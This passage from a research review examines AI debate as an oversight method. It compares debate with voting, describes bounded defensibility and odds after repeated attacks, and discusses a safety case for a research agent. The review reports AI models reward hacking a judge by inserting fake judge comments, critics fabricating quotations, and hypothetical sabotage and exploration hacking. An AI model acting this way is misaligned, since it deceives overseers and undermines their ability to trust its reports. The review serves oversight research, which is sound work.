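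The dilemmas had no answer key, so the study can't show whether well-defended answers are more often correct. A model might even score well through unjustified confidence. If a critical question exposes a real uncertainty, a model that narrows its claim may be reasoning better than one that holds firm, but narrowing the claim tends to lower the score. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one. The questions also came from a standard list, not from an opponent looking for the weakest point.

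The models were slightly better at defending the reasoning they had produced before deciding than the explanation they gave afterward, perhaps partly because they could see both texts when defending the reasoning but only the explanation when defending the explanation. Each model whose reasoning the researchers could read used a different type of argument in its reasoning than in its explanation on at least 20% of the dilemmas. A debate about the explanation may therefore examine an argument that did not lead to the decision.

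### When models discuss and then vote

Many papers on AI debate study multi-agent debate, a looser procedure in which models have no opponent to beat. The models read one another's answers, revise their own and usually vote. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 such studies and found no accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Each system combines about a dozen design choices, so results are hard to compare when papers don't report all of them.

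One simpler check is to skip the discussion and take a vote on the first answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two methods using five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy when every copy could read the others' answers.

| Model | One answer | Vote, no discussion | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
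| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Discussion usually beat a single answer, but not a vote among the same copies before they started talking. That vote also took less computation, since the discussion had to produce the same first answers before continuing. Most of Qwen's loss came from simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time before discussion and 76% after two rounds. On the other six sets, Qwen averaged 73.2% without discussion and 73.4% with two rounds, while Llama still lost about 2.5 points.

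Choi and colleagues explain the pattern by modeling each agent's belief as a tally. Suppose five agents each start with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, and answer at random in proportion to their points. Each is right 60% of the time. After a round, every agent adds a point for each answer it has seen, including its own. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the tally becomes six to four and the chance of a right answer is still 60%, though it can rise or fall in a particular discussion. A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale.

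Voting raises accuracy above 60%, because independent errors tend to cancel. A majority of the five agents is right 68% of the time if they vote immediately. If they exchange answers once before voting, that falls to 67%, because they have all picked up the same mistakes.

The martingale result assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. An agent that learns the trial was unblinded adds one point for "the drug doesn't work", just as it would for an answer with no explanation. The theorem explains why swapping opinions may achieve nothing, but it can't show that a good objection is useless, because the model contains no objections. Choi and colleagues also found that discussion improved when they gave correct answers more influence than incorrect ones.

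Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a model that allows for persuasion. Suppose that each round corrects 30% of the agents who are wrong and misleads 10% of those who are right. Accuracy then moves toward 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. A group that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 66% after one round, and a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%. This could explain why the same kind of discussion helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones. In this model, discussion helps an already accurate group only if it rarely misleads agents who are right.

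### Voting at the same cost

Several tests from 2026 compare discussion with voting on similar budgets. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents (2026)*, three small models discussed questions for three rounds and beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on common sense. They had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers. The discussions produced about as much text as the nine answers, but used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) when the count included what the models read.

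*Think More or Read More? (2026)* compares discussion between models with voting at six token budgets. Discussion ranged from 0.4 points behind voting to 0.7 points ahead, and every difference was within the margin of error. Both did better than one model reasoning at greater length, so the benefit came from having several attempts, whether or not the models communicated.

In some experiments, discussion did worse than a model working alone. In *The Cost of Consensus (2026)*, a single Qwen model told to work carefully and check its answers got 66.7% of a set of hard knowledge questions right using 619 tokens, while a discussion got 60.7% right using 17,401. Part of the gain may come from the wording of the instructions, which differed from those in the discussion. Models that corrected their own answers without seeing anyone else's generally did better still.

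*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases (2026)* reports that discussion slightly beat voting on average under matched limits. The average gain was small because discussion did better on many questions and worse on many others. Discussion would be much more useful if an overseer could tell in advance which questions would benefit. But the researchers' signals, taken from three initial votes, were better at finding questions where discussion was safe than questions where it helped.

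Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies. Discussion had beaten a single answer in 123 of the comparisons that also reported a multi-sample baseline, but 53 of those advantages disappeared against that baseline. Across the studies, discussion averaged 4.2 points below baselines that used repeated samples or a matched budget. In a new experiment on difficult exam questions, discussion scored 1.5 points below voting when both used the same number of tokens.

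In all of these discussions, every model had the same information, so the models had little to tell one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore also tried a task in which each model held a different piece of the evidence. Discussion did better than a vote that used less compute, but worse than a placebo in which the messages had the wrong content, and worse than guessing among the four options. Dividing the evidence gives models a reason to communicate, but they still have to pass on the right facts and combine them correctly.

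These experiments provide more evidence about cooperation than about opposition, but they do show that when answers improve after a discussion, an overseer should first check whether a vote would have produced the same answers. Tests of debate before a judge rarely include that comparison.

### Learning from the majority and the minority

A discussion can also supply training data. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, had three copies of a small model answer mathematics problems, read one another's reasoning and answer again. They used the majority's final answers as good training examples and the others as bad ones, without checking either against an answer key. They compared this with two methods that trained on a vote taken before any discussion.

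Training on the discussions gave the best single-model accuracy in six of eight combinations of model and problem set. On competition problems, a Llama model with eight billion parameters gained 17.1 points from training on the discussions and at most 7.5 from training on the votes. The smallest model, Qwen-2B, gained slightly more from the votes on both sets. Besides agreement on better answers, the discussion method had the advantages of generating a second round of answers and showing the models their peers' reasoning during training.

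Part of the improvement came from the models learning to finish their answers before the researchers' 256-token cutoff. In discussions between copies of Qwen-2B, the share of unusable responses fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. The gains persisted in later tests without the limit, so finishing in time doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the method rewards agreement, and Samanta and colleagues warn that it may amplify biases the copies already share, whereas an opponent in the original debate game has an incentive to disagree.

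Majorities also overrule correct answers. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had models from three different companies discuss 1,754 questions for two rounds. After discussion, the models split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of these, about one in four. Majority voting was right on 74.3% of all questions. A perfect rule for when to side with the dissenter would have raised this to 84.3%.

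Always siding with the dissenter would make the results much worse, so He and colleagues trained a small statistical program to decide when to do so. It used 22 features of the discussion, including whether the dissenter had kept the same position, whether the dissenter had introduced new evidence, and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. When the program overturned a vote, it was right 81.2% of the time. When a language model read the same discussions and made the decisions itself, it overturned so many correct votes that the results got worse overall.

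This is evidence that how an answer fares in an argument can provide information that the final vote does not. The 81.2% may be too high, because He and colleagues used the correct answers to choose a separate cutoff for overturning the vote on each set of questions. The program also needed correct answers to learn which dissenters to believe. An overseer could train such a program on questions that people can already settle, but the same signs might not identify a correct dissenter on questions that people can't.

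## What may an overseer conclude from a debate that was won?

An answer that wins a debate has withstood the objections that one opponent raised. How much an overseer can conclude from this depends on how hard the opponent tried and how likely it was to find a flaw if there was one. A weak opponent loses to false answers almost as often as to true ones, so its defeat is little evidence that an answer is true.

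### Measuring the effort a position withstands

In Dung's theory, a claim either belongs to an admissible set or does not. Bricman (2023), in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, proposed a graded version for debates between language models, called bounded defensibility. It is the smallest advantage in power that lets some opponent reliably defeat a party holding the position:

δ(A) = the smallest d such that a defender of A with power p reliably loses to some opponent with power d × p

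Power is a debater's computation multiplied by how efficiently the debater uses it. "Reliably" means the difference is statistically significant over many debates. The opponent may argue from any position. If δ(A) is 10, defeating A takes at least ten times the defender's power. If δ(A) is 0.1, a tenth of the defender's power is enough.

In the drug example, an opponent as powerful as the defender might never ask who employed the auditor, while one four times as powerful asks and starts winning. If the defender has no answer to that question, A was never defensible in Dung's sense, even though it would have won a debate between equals.

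The idea goes back to Chesñevar and Simari's *Some Theoretical Considerations on Resource-Bounded Defeasible Argumentation* (1996). They observed that real disputes have limited resources, so one can't say whether a claim is ultimately justified without considering those limits. They suggested measuring how justified a claim is by the resources used in the dispute.

A developer can test only the opponents it has. An opponent that wins reliably sets an upper limit on δ(A), but losing opponents don't set a lower limit, however many there are, because an opponent arguing from an untried position might have done better. A claim with a high δ can also be false, since an obfuscated argument, whose flaw takes a great deal of work to find, would score well.

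The first implementation gave weak results. Bricman's team built ArgRank, a program that judges debates. It estimates how strongly each statement supports the others and gives the most weight to statements that other weighty statements support. The team then trained a language model, DebateGPT, to win debates against itself, with ArgRank's scores as the reward. On 35 test debates, ArgRank agreed with the majority of three human evaluators 54% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. A partly manual method, in which people wrote out the arguments formally, ranked them and applied grounded semantics, agreed 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the people who ranked the arguments, since they used their own judgment of which were stronger.

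The trained DebateGPT beat its untrained version in 59% of 64 debates, a margin that chance could easily produce. None of these tests measured δ for any claim.

One reader objected that the project had not shown that the models became better at arguing, and that winning an argument easily becomes disconnected from finding the truth, in both people and AI systems. This can happen without lying, if a system's search for good arguments gradually adapts to whatever else the judging process rewards. Bricman agreed that the results were poor and planned to replace ArgRank with standard methods from argumentation theory.

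The book's last chapter raises the more basic problem that some false claims may have no coherent objection to them. If so, even an exhaustive search that finds no objections doesn't show that a claim is true. The fact that nobody has found such a false claim doesn't rule this out, because that argument assumes every false claim has a coherent objection. The chapter also warns that a debater with unlimited computing power could invent a whole world consistent with a false claim, so debates about physical facts need shared access to the evidence.

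### The odds after ten attacks

An overseer doesn't need a guarantee if true claims survive attack much more often than false ones. Suppose each attack defeats a false claim with probability 0.3 and a true one with probability 0.05, and the attacks are independent. True claims sometimes lose because a defender replies badly or a judge makes a mistake. The chances of surviving ten attacks are:

- for a true claim, 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599
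- for a false claim, 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

A true claim is therefore about 21 times as likely to survive the debate as a false one. If a claim had a 50% chance of being true before the debate, surviving raises that chance to 95%. If it had a 10% chance, surviving raises it to 70%.

Suppose that attackers never check a fifth of false claims, such as the claim that the trial's patients were typical, and that these always survive. The chance that a false claim survives ten attacks becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028, or about 0.22, and the ratio falls to about 2.7 to 1. The claim that started at 50% now reaches only 73%, and the one that started at 10% reaches 23%.

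More attacks of the same kind don't fix this, and an overseer would gain more from one attacker who looks somewhere new than from another twenty who look in the same places. With these numbers, the ratio peaks at nine attacks and falls to about 1.1 to 1 by thirty, because each attack gives the judge another chance to reject a true claim by mistake, while hidden falsehoods always survive. That last assumption is somewhat pessimistic, since a judge would presumably sometimes reject hidden falsehoods by mistake too. If the judge does so as often as with true claims, ten attacks give a ratio of 4.2 to 1, but no number of attacks can raise it above 5 to 1. In general, the ratio can't exceed one divided by the share of falsehoods that are hidden.

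The attacks may also not be independent. If ten copies of one model all raise the same objection and the judge rules the same way each time, the ten attacks count as one, and the ratio is 0.95 / 0.7, or about 1.4 to 1. If the copies differ a little, the ratio falls somewhere between 1.4 and 21. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, expect that assigning a model an opposing role can bring out objections it would otherwise be unlikely to write. But they warn that agreement among a model's own attempts may reflect its training and not the world.

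An overseer who rejects every claim that loses even one of ten debates would throw out 40% of the true ones. With the numbers above, nine wins and one loss still favor truth by 2.6 to 1, while eight wins and two losses favor falsehood by about 3 to 1. Counting wins and losses makes sense only if the judge can't tell good objections from bad ones. If the judge can open the enrollment records and see that the clinics turned away severe cases, that objection alone is enough to reject the claim.

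These probabilities are invented. An overseer could estimate the first two by running debates about claims whose truth is already known. The share of hidden falsehoods is much harder to estimate, because people tend to know the truth only in areas they have already examined.

### From winning debates to honesty

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacenter for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacenter. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

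The safety case depends on four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game. More exactly, it has come close to a global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because the developers keep debating the agent's answers and retraining it.
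4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The second claim links winning debates to honesty, which Buhl and colleagues define as giving correct answers. Since nobody can compare the agent's answers with the truth, they compare them with the output of a hypothetical procedure, M. M writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge assess every path through them, which would take far too much computation to run. The safety case has to show that the trained agent's answers match those of a slightly altered version of M, and that those answers are mostly correct.

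Showing that the answers match requires a mathematical proof about the debate protocol, including its resistance to obfuscated arguments. Showing that M is mostly right is harder. Some truths, such as those that experts know from experience, may not fit into a chain of explicit reasons. The human judgments must also be free of large systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a bias that always favors the same kind of argument will not. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

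They leave two boxes for evidence blank. One is for evidence supporting the assumption that small errors in M's inputs don't change its conclusions. The other is for evidence that exploration hacking is the main reason training might settle on the wrong equilibrium, a claim they call "mostly a hunch". Exploration hacking means that a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it.

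Ruling this out requires what they call exploration guarantees, which nobody yet knows how to provide. One idea is to freeze the first debater and keep training its opponent. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, it probably was not holding back. Lechner and colleagues argue that research on scalable oversight should center on learning. The first claim illustrates why, because a proof that good, honest debaters exist is not enough if training doesn't find them.

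The sketch puts a limit on the average error rate, but does not conclude that an answer is right because it won one debate. A limit on the average is enough only where a few errors do little harm. Suppose sabotage takes 20 bad actions, a run has 2,000 actions, and the error rate is one in a thousand. An average run then contains two bad actions, and if errors are independent, 20 in one run is extremely unlikely. But the same rate allows 200 bad actions over a hundred runs, and an agent that saved them all for one run would have ten times as many as it needed. The sketch therefore also needs evidence about how errors cluster.

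For the final research paper, the developers would run several debates and use the paper only if every debate ended with it judged true. This works like the ten attacks above and has the same weakness, because the same error could go unnoticed in every debate.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

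### What a debate result should state

A conclusion such as "The drug works" or a verdict such as "A won" contains too little information for an overseer to use. Chang and Chang propose that AI systems write a record whenever a piece of reasoning leads to a lasting change, such as a stored memory or an approved plan. The record includes what the system claimed, what evidence it offered, what it tested, what failed and what is still missing. They compare it to a flight recorder, which makes it possible to investigate a crash but doesn't fly the plane. They have not yet tested whether these records improve decisions.

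A similar record of a debate would need at least the following entries, shown here for the drug example.

| Entry | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rule | Grounded, so a tie counts against the drug | Under preferred semantics, A could pass even if the dispute about blinding was a tie |
| Order | Ten debates, with each side speaking last in five | A might have won only because its defender had the last word |
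| Attack budget | 2,000 words per opponent and one hour with the trial's files | A flaw that takes a week to find could remain |
| Independence of the attackers | Five copies each of two models, both trained on the same medical journals | The ten attacks may be worth little more than two |
| What the judge checked | Opened the audit report, but took the description of the patients on trust | The claim that the patients were typical has no support beyond silence |

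The record should also include the number of debates the developer ran, counting the ones that A lost. On the numbers above, if a developer puts 100 false claims through ten attacks each, about three will survive, even with no hidden falsehoods. Someone who sees only the records for those three will think the claims are well supported. The record should also include the judge's opinion before the debate, which Carro and colleagues recorded in their experiments.

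With such a record, an overseer can revise a conclusion without starting over. If the auditor turns out to work for the manufacturer, the record shows that A depended on the audit, so the overseer knows to reopen the question. But a correct verdict doesn't make the whole exchange safe, because an honest debater can still choose which true things the judge learns and how to frame them (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*).

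### Winning by something other than truth

A common objection to debate is that stronger debaters may simply be more persuasive. In the example of the ten attacks, suppose training teaches defenders of false claims to avoid half their defeats through persuasion, so that each attack succeeds with probability 0.15 instead of 0.3. The ratio after ten attacks then falls from 21:1 to about 3:1, and an overseer who still used the old ratio would be far too confident.

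Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric can sway human judges even when the facts stay the same. They rewrote one side's speeches in the detective debates to make them longer, add jargon, include fallacies or anchor the reader on an early impression. Overall, the changes moved judgments toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2). They helped both the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect.

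This probably overstates the danger. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never replied to the new version. In a real debate, the opponent could point out the fallacy or explain the jargon. But these were single rewrites by a model following a prompt, and a debater that trains against the same judge for thousands of rounds would have many more chances to learn what sways it.

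Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested that kind of training on a Gemini model solving competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model acted as the judge, and its approval was the reward. The training never used the correct answers. In the version without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, it did so in about 90% of them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

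In the debate version, a copy of the model criticized each solution and earned a reward when the judge rejected that solution. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer than without the critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. More importantly, it stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that holds steady is much safer than one that peaks and then collapses.

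The same experiments also support the objection. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favored length. A 150-word limit prevented this but also kept critics from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, critics did win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute this partly to that study's easier problems and limits on reasoning length.

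With a weaker judge, critics invented quotations and claimed the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge, although the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

Another of their tests separates the ability to recognize the truth from the ability to convey it. A critic trained with the correct answers quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. So the honest side may lose a debate even when it can identify exactly what is wrong.

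Carro and colleagues found that models argue better for what they believe, but this helps an overseer only if those beliefs are mostly true. The training results are stronger evidence that opponents can limit the influence of persuasion, but they come from mathematics, where a wrong step is wrong no matter who judges it. Kenton and colleagues caution that on questions without clear answers, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones. An overseer can at least repeat a debate with a different judge, in case the winner relied on a trick that works only on the first.

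### Checking consistency across debates

A judge who follows a single line of argument can miss a debater changing the meaning of a word. Suppose the drug's defender says the patients "improved". In one branch of the argument this means they reported feeling better, and in another it means their blood tests returned to normal. Each branch may look sound to a judge who sees only that branch. Buhl and colleagues list this as a way to defend a false claim even when the entire tree of arguments is written out, because the judges see only its end points.

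Cross-examination addresses the problem by adding a consistency check to the debate. The opponent can question a separate copy of the debater, which has no access to what the first copy has said since. If one copy answers that "improved" refers to feelings and the other answers that it refers to blood tests, the opponent shows the judge both answers. Copies of an honest debater can give the same answer without coordinating.

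In theory, with perfect debaters and a judge limited to polynomial time, cross-examination also expands the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. The judge couldn't read such a solution, but separate copies of a debater can be questioned about different parts of it, and they have to describe the same solution to avoid contradicting one another. Prover-estimator debate, which Buhl and colleagues had in mind for their safety case, doesn't include this check. They hope future protocols can combine it with cross-examination.

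Holland and colleagues add a check for small, repeated distortions to the doubly efficient protocol, in which one debater states a probability at each step and the opponent can dispute it. Suppose the true probability is always 50% and the judge tolerates errors of up to five points. A debater who says 53% every time never loses a dispute, even though every error is in the same direction. The check detects differences that persist over many rounds. Over 2,500 steps, chance would move the average by only about one point, so a steady error of three points would be noticeable. The check requires extra work from the judge, and it limits only this kind of distortion.

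An overseer can also compare what a model says in different debates. Suppose the model wins the debate about the drug partly by saying that the trial's patients were typical. In a later debate about whether hospitals should give the drug to severe cases, it wins by saying that the trial excluded such cases. The two statements can't both be true, so comparing them reveals a falsehood that neither opponent challenged. The overseer can then hold a third debate about which statement is false.

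Checking a model for contradictions across debates works best if the overseer chooses questions for which the same lie would help in one debate and hurt in another. It also requires debaters to choose their own answers. If the rules assign sides, a model will contradict itself simply because it followed instructions.

Comparing debates won't reveal a false claim that the model believes. A developer who punishes contradictions during training may also teach a dishonest model to tell the same false story every time. Keeping the story consistent should get harder as the debates cover more related subjects, especially if opponents can check the original evidence as well as the model's earlier statements.
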